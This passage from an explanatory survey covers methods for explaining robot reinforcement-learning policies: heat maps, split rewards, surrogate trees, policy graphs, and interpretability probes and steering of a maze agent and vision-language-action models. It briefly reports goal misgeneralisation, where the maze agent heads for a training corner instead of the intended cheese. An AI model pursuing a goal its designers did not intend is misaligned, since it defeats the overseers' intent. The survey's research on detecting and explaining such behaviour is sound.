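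Neither theorem covers the robot experiments. The program shifted the actions but not the states, and only a finite number of times. The table-tennis reward is also far from linear, since it depends on whether the racket touches the ball. Kekić and colleagues conjecture that if the shifts leave out part of the possible range, infinitely many other explanations could reduce the mismatch to zero. The bumps and the normality term rule out some of these explanations, but researchers still need to check the heat maps against what the policy does.

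### A pendulum that preferred one direction

The simpler of the two robot tasks is to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. The motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the policy must build momentum by swinging it back and forth. The reward penalizes deviation from the upright position, speed and torque. Kekić and colleagues shifted the torque during the first 75 of 200 steps and used the total reward from the remaining steps as the target.

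For one policy, the heat maps showed two kinds of episode. The policy did well when the pendulum started at the lower right and swung clockwise, and worse when it started at the lower left and swung anticlockwise. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain RL Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), the slides for a conference talk, gives the average rewards as −28.01 for starts on the right and −30.38 for starts on the left, each with a standard error of 0.04.

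The difference is only about 8 per cent, but the task can't be the cause, because it is the same in both directions. The simulator set the starting angle at random, so comparing the two sides is itself a fair experiment, and it shows that the policy handles one side less well. It doesn't explain how the policy became lopsided, though chance events in training are a likely reason. The linear version of the method did not detect the pattern.

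A second policy often failed to hold the pendulum upright. It let the pendulum tip over in the positive direction, then pushed it through a full turn to get it back up. The intervention map showed that more negative torque would raise the reward, especially towards the end of the 75 steps. Kekić and colleagues interpret this as a need for more negative torque near the top, and the pendulum's recorded movements support this interpretation. The map contains only the time and size of each shift, so "near the top" comes from comparing it with those movements. The linear version also indicated that more negative torque would help this policy.

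Engineers could test the diagnosis by adding a little negative torque whenever the pendulum is near the top. If the reward rose, that would confirm the diagnosis, and the added torque would serve as a crude fix.

### Why the arm missed

The joint at the base of the table-tennis arm provides most of the swing. Its heat map showed that episodes went well if the arm swung back before the ball arrived and forward as it arrived, and badly if the arm swung forward too early. The linear version could show that the moments around contact mattered most, but not which positions were good or bad at those moments.

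Other heat maps showed that the robot had more trouble with balls travelling towards the outside edge of the table and balls bouncing close to the net. Kekić and colleagues checked these findings by plotting where 400 missed balls passed the racket. More passed above it than below, and more on the outer side than the inner side. The heat maps for two other joints were consistent with this. A fairly high, outstretched racket was associated with a high reward, and a lower racket near the base with a low one.

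The check shows where the balls passed the racket, not where they bounced, so it supports the finding about wide balls better than the one about balls that bounce near the net. It also includes only misses. If the launcher fired mostly wide balls, most misses would be wide even for a robot that handled every ball equally well. Showing that wide balls are harder would require comparing the robot's miss rates for wide and central balls.

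Shifting the muscle pressures can change the timing of a swing but not the ball's path before the racket touches it. The maps' findings about the ball, unlike the one about the swing, therefore depend on differences between launches. Those differences can be causes too, but a ball that bounces near the net also differs in its height and speed when it reaches the racket, and the experiment never varied these separately.

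The right-hand side of the heat maps is harder to interpret because episodes differ in length. An episode ends when the racket hits the ball, usually between steps 90 and 100, but lasts until about step 125 to 135 if the racket misses. To make all episodes equally long, the program fills the remaining steps with zeros. A nonzero joint angle at step 110 therefore indicates that the robot has already missed, and a contribution to Z there could reflect the result of the miss instead of its cause. The early swing comes before contact, so this problem doesn't affect it directly.

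Some of the early swings may also come from the random shifts rather than the policy itself. Kekić and colleagues limited this risk by keeping the shifts small. An engineer could address it by measuring how often the arm swings early without any shifts, then delaying those swings by a few steps and counting the hits.

### Performance over many episodes, not one action

The method explains why some episodes earn more reward than others. "It loses points by swinging too early" is a useful causal explanation for someone trying to improve the robot, but it doesn't explain why the network swings early. The network might respond too strongly to the ball's speed, or it might have learned to allow for a longer muscle delay than the robot actually has. To find out, researchers would have to change the policy's inputs, such as the ball's speed, or signals inside the network, and see how the swing changes.

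The method also can't determine why the robot missed a particular ball. Suppose the robot swung early at a wide ball that bounced near the net. All three facts would lower Z, and the heat maps would show by how much. But the maps describe averages, like the lane-change frequencies in the previous section, so they can't show whether a later swing would have hit this ball.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) describes a method for giving credit to single actions and tests it by training agents. One test is a 100-step game in which an agent's choices lead to a "skill" branch or a "luck" branch. On the skill branch, the last action determines the reward. On the luck branch, the agent has a 50 per cent chance of a reward early on, whatever it does afterwards. The method correctly gave the last action no credit on the luck branch. When the researchers added a lot of noise to the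 rewards, agents trained with this method did better than agents trained with any of the alternatives. This was because the real and counterfactual outcomes had the same noise, as in replays that reuse stored random numbers.

Kekić and colleagues' heat maps also need a skilled reader. The program outputs coloured charts, and the researchers supplied the phrases about early swings and clockwise starts. Someone standing beside the robot would need an engineer to put the findings into words. The researchers didn't run a user study, so we don't know whether other engineers would read the charts the same way or could use them to predict a policy's behaviour or repair it.

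### From the simulated arm to a real one

The simulated arm is based on a physical one, but Kekić and colleagues didn't test their explanations on hardware. That is a serious gap because the arm's air muscles are hard to simulate. Their behaviour changes with temperature and wear, and depends on their previous pressures. Büchler, Guist and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play Table Tennis From Scratch using Muscular Robots*, considered it infeasible to simulate the arm, so they trained the physical one and simulated only the balls, using recordings of real launches. The resulting policy hit 96 per cent of 107 real balls and returned about three quarters of them to the other side of the table.

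Small physical differences can greatly change a policy's performance. In *Safe & Accurate at Speed with Tendons*, Guist, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built a successor with much less friction than the original arm and used identical training settings to repeat an experiment in which the robot learned to smash. The new arm hit the ball twice as fast and more accurately. The best moment to begin a swing depends on how quickly the muscles respond, so a swing that is too early in the simulator could be well timed on a real arm.

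Repeating the whole analysis on hardware would be slow. Büchler and colleagues' arm took about 14 hours to play some 15,700 strokes, including resets. At that rate, ten million episodes would take more than a year of continuous play, and the longest uninterrupted run that Guist and colleagues describe lasted 25 days. Random changes to the commands would also be riskier for most other robots than for this arm. Büchler and colleagues warn that the abrupt commands their policy sent during training would probably damage an ordinary motor-driven arm of the same size. Small shifts would be gentler, but they could still make a walking robot fall. It would be more practical to find likely causes in the simulator and test only those on the real robot. A few hundred balls might be enough to check whether a later swing helps.

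The method would need further work for robots that rely on cameras. A heat map of a joint angle is readable because the angle means the same thing in every episode, whereas a single pixel might show the ball in one episode and the wall in the next. Kekić and colleagues suggest first using other methods to divide an image into objects or highlight its important regions. The explanation would also depend on whether that first step picked out the right things. For example, if the policy used the ball's shadow to judge its height but the first step left the shadow out, the shadow could not appear in any heat map.

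## Giving a policy named reasons: split rewards, decision trees and policy graphs

Researchers studying the table-tennis arm had to put its heat maps into words themselves. Designers can instead choose the words beforehand, either by naming the parts of the reward before training or by fitting a small model with named conditions to the trained policy. Both methods give explanations made of separate, readable items, but these items are the policy's own reasons only if the policy uses them to choose its actions.

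### Splitting the reward

A Q-learning agent normally learns a single value for each action. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues present a method in which the designer divides the reward into named parts, such as progress, collision risk and energy. The agent learns a separate action value for each part and takes the action whose values have the highest sum.

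In an invented example, a delivery robot slows down as it approaches a busy doorway. Its learned values are:

| Part of the reward | Slow down | Keep speed | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collision risk | −2 | −7 | +5 |
| Energy | −4 | −7 | +3 |
| Noise | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Progress | 12 | 18 | −6 |
| Smooth ride | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Total | 8 | 6 | +2 |

The differences explain the choice, but the list could be long if the designer split the reward into a dozen parts. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it to a *minimal sufficient explanation*. The program adds up the disadvantages of slowing down, which come to 7. It then adds up the advantages, largest first, until they exceed 7. Collision risk contributes 5, which is not enough, and energy brings the total to 8, so the explanation lists those two advantages.

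To show why one advantage isn't enough, the program drops the smaller of the two advantages, which leaves 5, and finds the fewest disadvantages that add up to more than 5. The loss of progress is enough by itself, at 6. The explanation is therefore that the robot slowed down because of collision risk and energy, despite the loss of progress.

This explanation passes the same causal test as SemaFORR's sentences. If an engineer removed the collision values from the sums, keeping speed would win 13 to 10. Without the energy values, keeping speed would win 13 to 12. Without the noise values, the robot would still slow down.

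The parts come close to discrete reasons, because the agent chooses by comparing their sums. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (2020) treats an explanation as sound only if it is tied to the agent's own calculation of what it prefers. The paper also extends the method to agents that feed named predictions into a second network instead of adding them up.

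Still, the parts explain only the last step of the decision. They don't show why the network predicts a larger collision penalty at full speed. The cause could be a person or a reflection in a glass door. Each part is also a single number, so it has the ambiguity that Yau and colleagues proved for action values in general.

### Parts that mislead

The parts have to describe the same future, but an older training method did not ensure this. It trained each part separately, as if the agent would go on to pursue that part alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues tried it in a small grid world, where the agent stopped directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Taking the treasure would have ended the game. The method calculated the value for gold as if the agent would later collect gold bars, and the value for treasure as if it would later take the treasure. Their sum made walking into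 the wall look better than taking the treasure at once.

Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every part on the assumption that the agent's next action will be the one with the highest total:

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α[r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺) − Q_c(s, a)]

Here r_c is the reward just received for part c, and a⁺ is the action with the highest total in the next state. The parts provably converge to the correct values if the agent stores them in a table, but the proof doesn't cover deep networks.

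The method can reveal that a reward works differently than its designer expected. In a spacecraft-landing game, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that the agent's choices depended almost entirely on shaping rewards, which designers add to guide training. Near the landing pad, the rewards for low speed and closeness to the pad determined the agent's choice, and the penalty for crashing had little effect.

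A badly chosen split can make the explanation useless even if all the values are correct. If one part called "safety" covers both people and shelves, it can't show which of them the robot was avoiding. Wang and colleagues' reward for their four-legged robot has a similar problem, because its main term puts the operator's command and the avoidance velocity inside a single exponential. Splitting the reward at its plus signs would therefore produce one part, "moving at the target velocity", that covers both obeying the operator and swerving away from grass.

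That robot's policy also doesn't calculate action values. Engineers could split its critic's predictions, but the policy doesn't use them to choose commands.

### A warehouse robot with five kinds of reward

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* lists several projects that combine split rewards with another kind of explanation. One of them, Iucci's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Risk Mitigation in Human-Robot Collaboration Scenarios* (2021), concerns a simulated TurtleBot in a warehouse it shares with people. Ordinary navigation software steers the robot, and a learned module multiplies its speed by one of twelve factors between 0 and 1.4.

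The five parts of the reward cover the distance to obstacles, a suitable speed, progress towards the goal, collisions, and whether the robot is turning towards the nearest obstacle. Iucci gave all of them except the collision part similar ranges, because a part with much larger numbers would outweigh the rest. The penalty for a collision is 5,000.

In one scene, the robot was close to a person and several other obstacles, and it stopped. A chart of the five parts shows that stopping had the highest total. In another scene, the robot was driving fast and turning towards an obstacle, and it chose a factor of 0.9 although 0.4 had the highest total. After training, the robot chose the factor with the highest total only 44.48 per cent of the time, and one of the top three 62.37 per cent of the time.

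The charts apparently show the reward that the designer's formula would give each action, whereas the robot chooses by comparing its networks' estimates of all future reward. If the charts showed those estimates, the robot would have chosen the top-scoring factor every time, since Iucci excluded the random actions it takes to explore. Such charts are good for finding questionable decisions, including the choice of 0.9, but explaining that choice would require the five learned values.

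### A tree fitted to a docking policy

Engineers who can't retrain a policy can fit a surrogate model, a simpler, readable model that imitates the policy's behaviour. *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022) does this for a network that docks a ship in a simulation of Trondheim harbour. The network receives the ship's position and heading relative to its berth, its speeds, and the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle. From these, it sets the force of three thrusters and the angle of two.

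The surrogate is a linear model tree, a decision tree in which each question is about a single input, such as whether the berth is more than 50 metres ahead. Each branch ends in a leaf, which contains a linear formula for each of the five outputs. One formula might be

force = 20 + 0.3 × (distance ahead) − 4 × (forward speed)

To fit the tree, Gjærum and colleagues ran the network from 800 starting points and recorded its inputs and outputs. A program then tries many questions. For each one, it divides the recordings into two groups, fits linear formulas to both, and measures the squared error between the formulas' results and the network's outputs. It keeps the question with the smallest error, then divides each group again in the same way. Gjærum and colleagues made the program try questions about position and heading first, then obstacles, then speeds, which produced smaller and more accurate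 trees.

The best tree has 312 leaves, and its average error is 1.3 to 2.2 per cent of each output's range. But the errors are very uneven. For one thruster, the average error is 3.55 kilonewtons, with a standard deviation of 7.78. If the errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, the standard deviation would be about 1.25 times the average error. The tree must therefore be very close to the network most of the time and far off occasionally.

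To explain a command, the program multiplies each input by its weight in the leaf's formula and shows which inputs contributed most. Gjærum and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores the questions that led to the leaf, although those matter too. The method gives no explanation when the leaf's output is constant.

They also had the trees steer the ship. The trees sometimes docked it, but the network did better on difficult approaches. They write that if a tree steered as well as the network, it could replace the network, and its explanations would then be certain to be correct. The tree would be in control, like the behaviour trees described earlier, but 312 leaves are too many for anyone to understand as a whole.

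### Using the tree to question the network

A less accurate tree can still help engineers find counterfactuals. In *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs*, Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022) use such a tree to search for a similar state where the action would have been clearly different. The search starts with the leaves nearest to the current one in the tree and favours small changes to few inputs. If someone asks why the ship took one action instead of another, the search looks for a state whose action is close to the alternative they named.

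The program then gives the state it has found to the network and reports the network's action. An explanation might be that the rear thruster would have reversed if the ship had been 5 metres closer to the quay. This would be true of the network even if the tree's formula were wrong, because the network itself supplied the action. But an inaccurate tree could make the search miss a smaller change that would also have reversed the thruster. The explanation also covers only one command, not the rest of the docking manoeuvre.

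The search took 0.036 seconds on average for the docking policy, fast enough to run while the ship is moving. Marfil and colleagues place the method at the level of counterfactuals, above the cube-stacking robot's explanations.

Some of the states the search finds are physically impossible. One of the test policies balances a pendulum, and its inputs include the horizontal and vertical positions of the pendulum's tip. The tip always lies on a circle, so changing only one of these positions nearly always moves it off the circle. Gjærum and colleagues suggest describing the pendulum by its angle instead, or restricting the search to points on the circle.

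### Counting what a policy does

A policy graph is a surrogate built by counting what the policy does. The designer writes a list of predicates, named conditions such as "the nearest obstacle is in the critical zone". A program records the policy as it runs, groups states by which predicates are true, and counts which actions the policy takes in each group and which states follow.

Iucci made a policy graph for the warehouse robot, using a method by Hayes and Shah. Three ranges of distance and three of speed give nine states. The program finds the most common action in each state, merges states with the same action, and describes the result in sentences such as "I will stop if the nearest obstacle is in the critical zone".

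The counts behind that sentence are less reassuring. When the robot was moving fast with an obstacle in the critical zone, these were its choices:

| Action | Share of choices (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Stop | 47.39 |
| Slow down | 22.73 |
| Keep the same speed | 15.32 |
| Speed up | 14.57 |

So the sentence was wrong more than half the time in the most dangerous of the nine states, where the robot sped up about one time in seven. Iucci collected the counts while the robot was still learning, so the finished policy may be more consistent. The sentences did expose a worse fault in a barely trained version of the policy, which most often sped up in this state.

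In *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs*, Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao tested a graph's fidelity, or how closely it matches the policy, by using it to choose actions. They trained networks to balance a pole on a cart, made a graph for each one, and ran a second agent that always took the graph's most common action. With the original ten predicates, this agent often dropped the pole or ran off the track. They concluded that the predicates didn't capture a situation the networks had learned to handle, in which the pole leans to one side but stays steady because the cart is moving, so they added two predicates for it.

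With twelve predicates, the graph agents balanced the pole for the full 200 steps in 78.16 per cent of runs, compared with 78.65 per cent for the networks. But when both started from the same positions, the correlation between their cart movements was only 0.26, so the graph agents often moved the cart differently. Climent and colleagues conclude that the graph roughly describes the general strategy but may not explain individual cases precisely.

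### From frequencies to intentions

Some researchers use policy graphs to ascribe desires and intentions to an agent. In *Explaining Agent Intentions*, Montese (2026) describes a method in which a desire is a particular action in a particular kind of state. The agent's intention is the probability that it will reach such a state and take that action.

Suppose a program has watched a driverless car near pedestrian crossings and made this graph:

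| State | Action | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approaching a crossing where a pedestrian is waiting | Brake (50%) | The car is slow at the crossing and the pedestrian is still there (90%), or the pedestrian has left (10%) |
| Approaching a crossing where a pedestrian is waiting | Keep speed (50%) | Traffic slows the car at the crossing and the pedestrian is still there (50%), or the car has passed (50%) |
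| Slow at the crossing, with the pedestrian still there | Stop (80%) or drive on (20%) | |

The designer suggests that the car may have a desire to let pedestrians cross, which here means stopping in the last of these states. To calculate the intention of an approaching car, the program adds up the probabilities of every route to that stop:

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.56

Once the car is slow at the crossing, its intention rises to 0.8.

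Montese points out that this number mixes how strongly the car pursues an outcome with how achievable the outcome is. The proposed remedy is to also calculate the *potential intention*, the highest value the car could reach by choosing its actions for this desire alone. If the car always braked and stopped, the value would be 0.9, so a car at 0.56 is well below its potential. On a road where pedestrians often gave up waiting and the maximum was 0.56, the same score would mean the car was doing all it could.

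Montese wants to use these comparisons to explain how an agent handles several intentions at once, which existing methods don't do. In the main example, a car changing lanes brakes hard when another vehicle cuts in. The explanation would be that the car intended both to change lanes and to stay safe, and prioritized safety when the two conflicted. Montese also plans to map which intentions help, hinder or have no effect on one another. The work is in progress, and Montese reports no results yet.

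Montese and colleagues applied an earlier version of the method to recordings of real driving. It can flag undesirable behaviour such as ignoring stop signs, but it is less convincing at explaining what caused a behaviour. One of its explanations is that a car stopped because it had "a high intention to avoid collisions". That intention is a number calculated from how the car usually behaves, including how often it stops in such situations. The car's controller never used that value, so the number can't have caused the stop.

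### Is the surrogate's reason the policy's reason?

Critics of surrogates object that a reason found in the tree or graph belongs to the tree or graph, not to the policy. High average agreement doesn't answer this objection, because the surrogate can still fail in the cases people are most likely to ask about. Suppose a tree's commands match a robot's in 9,950 of 10,000 recorded moments, or 99.5 per cent. Suppose also that a person stepped out in front of the robot in 50 of the 10,000 moments, and the tree matched the robot in only 10 of those 50, or 20 per cent. Fitting the tree by average error does little to correct this, because 50 moments hardly affect the average.

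Even perfect agreement on recordings wouldn't show that a decision tree relies on the same inputs as the network. A tree that checked for pedestrians could match the driving network that responded only to its dashboard light.

Defenders of surrogates can reply with Dennett's view that reasons are whatever lets us predict an agent's behaviour reliably. We explain other people's actions by their intentions without examining their brains, and Montese argues that we can explain artificial agents in the same way. This is a reasonable defence of using a policy graph to tell warehouse staff what a robot usually does near them, provided that somebody has checked its predictions.

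But the reply doesn't cover cases that a surrogate predicts wrongly. The tree in the example gets 40 of the 50 emergencies wrong, so even on Dennett's view it doesn't give the robot's reasons in those 40. The tree that checks for pedestrians would also fail if someone covered the dashboard light. If defenders also count predictions about changed scenes, they have to run the same experiments on the policy as someone looking for causes.

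## Looking for causes inside the network: a maze policy and robot foundation models

Experiments on a policy need not stop at its inputs and outputs. Researchers can also record and change its activations, the numbers that the network calculates on the way from an observation to a command. Some of these might work like reasons. Suppose a delivery robot's network contains a number that is high whenever a person is ahead. An engineer could make three claims about it, and each needs its own evidence:

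| Claim | Test |
| --- | --- |
| The network contains the information | Use the number to guess whether a person is ahead, and check the guesses on new recordings |
| The number can change the action | Raise it in an empty corridor and see whether the robot slows down |
| The number produced this action | Restore the moment when the robot slowed down, set the number to its value for an empty corridor, and see whether the robot still slows down |

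A network can contain information that has no effect on its commands. Even if raising a number inside the network always slows the robot, the robot may have slowed on a particular day because of a wet floor.

### A maze agent and its cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained by trial and error in simulated mazes. The agent is a 3.5-million-weight network that takes in a small picture of the maze and moves one square at a time. In training, it earned 10 points for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner.

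When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the corner instead. In 5,239 runs where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, it reached the cheese about 71 per cent of the time. The designers had rewarded only reaching the cheese, but heading for the corner would also have worked well during training, so the reward didn't determine which habit the agent would learn. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a trained system competently pursues a goal its designers didn't intend.

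Mini and colleagues could predict the agent's choice 82 per cent of the time using three distances between the cheese, the corner and the square where the routes divide. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even when they took the number of steps into account, whereas an ideal maze-solver would consider only the steps.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels, which are laid out like coarse maps of the maze. The researchers inspected these channels and found 11 with high values where the cheese was. To test whether the agent used those 11, they replaced the values in them with values from another maze and checked whether the agent's most probable move changed at the square where the routes divide. Across 200 mazes, the move changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different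 place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The changes when the cheese was in the same place suggest that the channels also carry a little information about things other than the cheese's position.

This experiment comes close to explaining particular decisions, because everything else about the maze stays the same. When the move changed, the agent would have preferred a different move if those channels had encoded a different location for the cheese. When the move didn't change, the new location might have been in the same direction, the agent might have been heading for the corner anyway, or other parts of the network might have supplied the cheese's real position.

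Mini and colleagues could also redirect the agent by changing just one of the 32,768 activations at this layer. They set a point in channel 55 to 5.5, and the agent often went to the matching part of the maze instead of to the cheese. To measure this, they took the probabilities of the n moves on the direct path to a target and calculated their geometric mean:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

In mazes of 13 by 13 squares with no cheese, the probability of each move along the path to the target averaged 0.647 after editing channel 55 and 0.695 after editing all 11 channels. This is far from full control, since an agent that made each move on a ten-step path with a probability of 0.647 would follow the whole path only 1.3 per cent of the time. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also use information about the cheese that doesn't pass through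 these channels. Targets far from the agent's usual route to the corner were the hardest to reach.

Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations. In Davidson's terms, though, a record of where the cheese is resembles a belief more than a want. The edits changed the cheese's apparent location, and the agent's tendency to approach cheese made it head there.

### Pushing the agent towards the corner

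The researchers also made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with it. When they subtracted this vector from the activations as the agent moved, the agent became much less likely to go for the cheese. In many mazes, though not all, this had the same effect as deleting the cheese from the picture. Adding the vector made no difference.

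The opposite happened with the top-right corner. The researchers altered a maze so that its paths reached farther into the top right, and subtracted the original maze's activations from the altered maze's. Adding the resulting vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it didn't make this less likely. The vector can therefore push the agent towards the corner, but the experiment gives no evidence that it does so in an ordinary maze.

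### Robot models with words inside

A vision-language-action model is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. Engineers usually start with a model trained on text and pictures, then train it to imitate recorded robot movements. Many experiments use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used the words left over from the earlier training as labels. Some layers of such a model calculate a weighted sum

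a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₘwₘ

where the weights a depend on the input and the vectors w are fixed. The model's original machinery for producing text can show which words each vector favours. One vector in the robot model π0 favours "tough", "strength" and "strong". Although π0 had learned to output only robot commands, its vectors showed recognisable patterns of words about as often as those of the model it was built from.

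Häon and colleagues steered a robot by picking out vectors associated with a word such as "fast" and fixing their weights at a high value. They tried this on OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters, in ten LIBERO tasks. The simulated arm's movements were 27.73 per cent larger on average with the "fast" vectors than with the "slow" ones, but the effect ranged from negligible to large depending on the settings. Since this compares two interventions, it doesn't show that the "fast" vectors made the arm faster than it would be with no intervention.

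They then used a UR5 arm and a smaller model, π0-FAST, which they trained on 75 recordings of the arm carrying a toy penguin at a low, medium or high level. The instructions did not mention the height. Across ten runs of each kind, activating six "low" vectors produced the lowest movements, but activating "high" vectors made little difference. The results for "slow" and "fast" were similar, though in that test the arm carried out only the normal commands while a computer recorded the commands the steered model would have given. Randomly chosen vectors had little effect, and adding the word to the instruction had less effect than activating the vectors.

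These experiments show that the "low" vectors can lower the arm's path, but not that the model uses them when the arm carries something low without steering. To test this, someone would have to switch the vectors off during such a movement and see whether the arm rose. The labels are also imprecise. The "slow" group included vectors for "safe", and Häon and colleagues warn that a group might mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

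### Splitting activations into features

A network keeps track of more quantities than a layer has numbers, so each number usually mixes several quantities. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It rebuilds each set of activations x from a few directions u, called features:

x ≈ b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₘuₘ

Here b is a constant and each α measures how active a feature is. Training penalises the sum of the α values as well as errors in the rebuilt activations, so most features are inactive at any moment.

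Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, applied this method to OpenVLA and to π0.5, a more recent relative of π0. Most features responded to particular demonstrations that the model had memorised. A few were more general, including some that became active whenever the robot grasped something, and activating these in LIBERO changed the robot's behaviour in the expected way. The researchers sorted a sample of features by watching the episodes that activated them, which can be difficult. For example, one feature responded most strongly to grasping chess pieces in a certain office, but also weakly to chessboards elsewhere.

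Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, argue that Swann and colleagues found few general features partly because of their method, which averaged all the activations for each camera frame. Ahmed and colleagues instead kept the activations for each image patch, word and part of the action separate. They also named features by a fixed rule rather than by eye. A feature gets a name from a prepared list, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next", and keeps it only if the name is true at least 90 per cent of the time the feature is active in new episodes.

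This rule establishes what a feature predicts. To test what the features do, the researchers held single features at a high value while a simulated robot worked. For 12 of 14 features named after movements in OpenVLA, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25 per cent to at least 92 per cent.

In π0.5, the same test moved the arm the wrong way. One feature reliably predicted movement in the positive x direction, but holding it high cut the share of such steps from 36 to 6 per cent. With random features, the share was 48 per cent. The name was right about what the arm was going to do and wrong about what the feature would make it do. (Fire engines are a good sign of a fire, but sending more of them doesn't make the fire bigger.)

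### Information the robot barely uses

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, trained probes, simple formulas that estimate a fact from activations, to tell which kind of instruction a model had received. The probes were right more than 99 per cent of the time. Yet the instruction sometimes made little difference to the robot. These are success rates in LIBERO, in per cent:

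| Model and group of tasks | Correct instruction | No instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT, object tasks | 100.0 | 96.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, goal tasks | 98.0 | 12.0 |
| π0.5, object tasks | 91.0 | 31.6 |
| π0.5, goal tasks | 92.6 | 5.8 |

In the object tasks, the scene largely shows what there is to do, so OpenVLA-OFT, a modified OpenVLA, hardly needed the instruction. In the goal tasks, the same scene allows several different tasks, so the instruction mattered a great deal. Even then, the robot might respond to only part of an instruction. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 runs.

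The opposite mistake is to conclude that a feature is unused because removing it has no effect. Switching off a single feature made no difference in 28 to 92 per cent of the combinations that Grant and colleagues tested, depending on the model. Several features often carry the same information, so the robot can work without any one of them. Researchers have to remove these features together, as with the two people standing equally close to a robot in the first section.

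Grant and colleagues also replaced whole sets of activations. They recorded π0.5's activations during one task, then copied them into the model, moment by moment, during another. In simulation, the robot's movements resembled the recorded task more than the new one 99.6 per cent of the time. On a physical UR10e arm, activations from a block-stacking task made the robot stack blocks in all 26 runs when the instruction was to put a toy in a bowl. The reverse worked in 18 of 26 runs. The robot never did the wrong task without the copied activations, and did so once in 48 runs when its activations were changed randomly by the same amount.

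When the researchers moved the object by 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm still went to the recorded position in all 50 runs. They conclude that the model replays movements tied to fixed positions, which would explain why it often fails after small changes to a scene. The experiment doesn't fully support this, because they had copied the activations into the last two of the 18 layers that produce the movement, which is close to replaying the commands themselves. The activations also came from a scene with the object in its old position, so even a model that located objects perfectly would have sent the arm there. Without the copied activations, the arm went to the object's new position.

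### Explaining one failure

Ahmed and colleagues use their named features to explain individual failures. When a gripper closes before it reaches a bowl, the model may have located the bowl incorrectly or started closing the gripper too early, and a video looks the same in both cases. If the feature for "gripper closing next" is active while the one for "gripper near the bowl" is not, their program reports that the decision to close came too early.

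At each step, the program records how active the named features are and have recently been, and combines these measurements z into a failure score. It compares the score with its average in successful attempts:

score − average score = w₁(z₁ − z̄₁) + w₂(z₂ − z̄₂) + …

Each z̄ is the average of a measurement over successful attempts, and each w is a learned weight. The features with the largest terms raised the score most. In simulation, the score works well as an alarm. For π0.5, it separated failed from successful attempts with an accuracy of 0.991, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and only 3 per cent of successful attempts set off the alarm.

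The explanations are less reliable. The program identified the type of failure correctly in 15 of 48 cases with OpenVLA. When a physical Franka arm was putting a pot and its lid on a stove, the program was right in 3 of the 8 cases the researchers could check. The equation explains the alarm exactly, but not the failure. An active "gripper closing next" feature might be a cause of the early closure or just a sign of it, and the reversed feature in π0.5 shows how different the two can be. An engineer could find out by restoring the simulation to just before the gripper closed, turning the feature down and checking whether the gripper waited. The Franka experiments don't answer this, because they tested the names and the alarm but not the effect of changing a feature.

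### Policies without words

Häon and colleagues' method depends on the model having a vocabulary. The four-legged robot's walking policy never had one, so its vectors can't be matched to words. Mini and colleagues didn't need words because the channels they studied looked like maps, but a list of activations in a walking policy doesn't form a recognisable picture.

One solution is to use physical quantities as labels. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) defines the counterpart of a concept as any number that depends on the physical state, which could include the height of a gripper. A simulator can supply many such numbers at every step, so researchers could search a walking policy for activations that vary with the body's tilt or the load on each foot. But the policy might depend on a mixture of tilt, speed and load that has no name. Researchers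 could write down its formula, but a bystander would learn little from it.

Quantities that vary smoothly cause another difficulty, even in models that use words. An ordinary sparse autoencoder may split the gripper's position among many features, each active in its own small region, so that no single feature represents position. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) therefore describes features with several coordinates each, which lets one feature represent a position in space.

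The researchers tested these features in the model MolmoAct2. They placed two objects at opposite ends of a table, told the model to pick up one, and edited features until the model's predicted movement went towards the other. In a late layer, editing one three-coordinate feature had 99.7 per cent of the effect of replacing the full activations, compared with 98.2 per cent for one ordinary feature. In an earlier layer that processes the image, editing about 20 of the new features had 85 per cent of the effect, and editing about 36 ordinary ones had 97 per cent. The new features are more compact, but they don't always give better control.

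### Training concepts to be causes

Another approach is to rebuild the last part of a policy so that it computes its commands from named concepts. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* does this for a simulated aircraft that follows another. It keeps most of the trained policy unchanged and adds a wrapper that converts the policy's last internal activations into four concepts: lead pursuit, lag pursuit, climb and dive. Two of these are present at any time, one for the type of pursuit and one for the vertical movement. A new output stage calculates the pitch and roll commands from the concepts alone.

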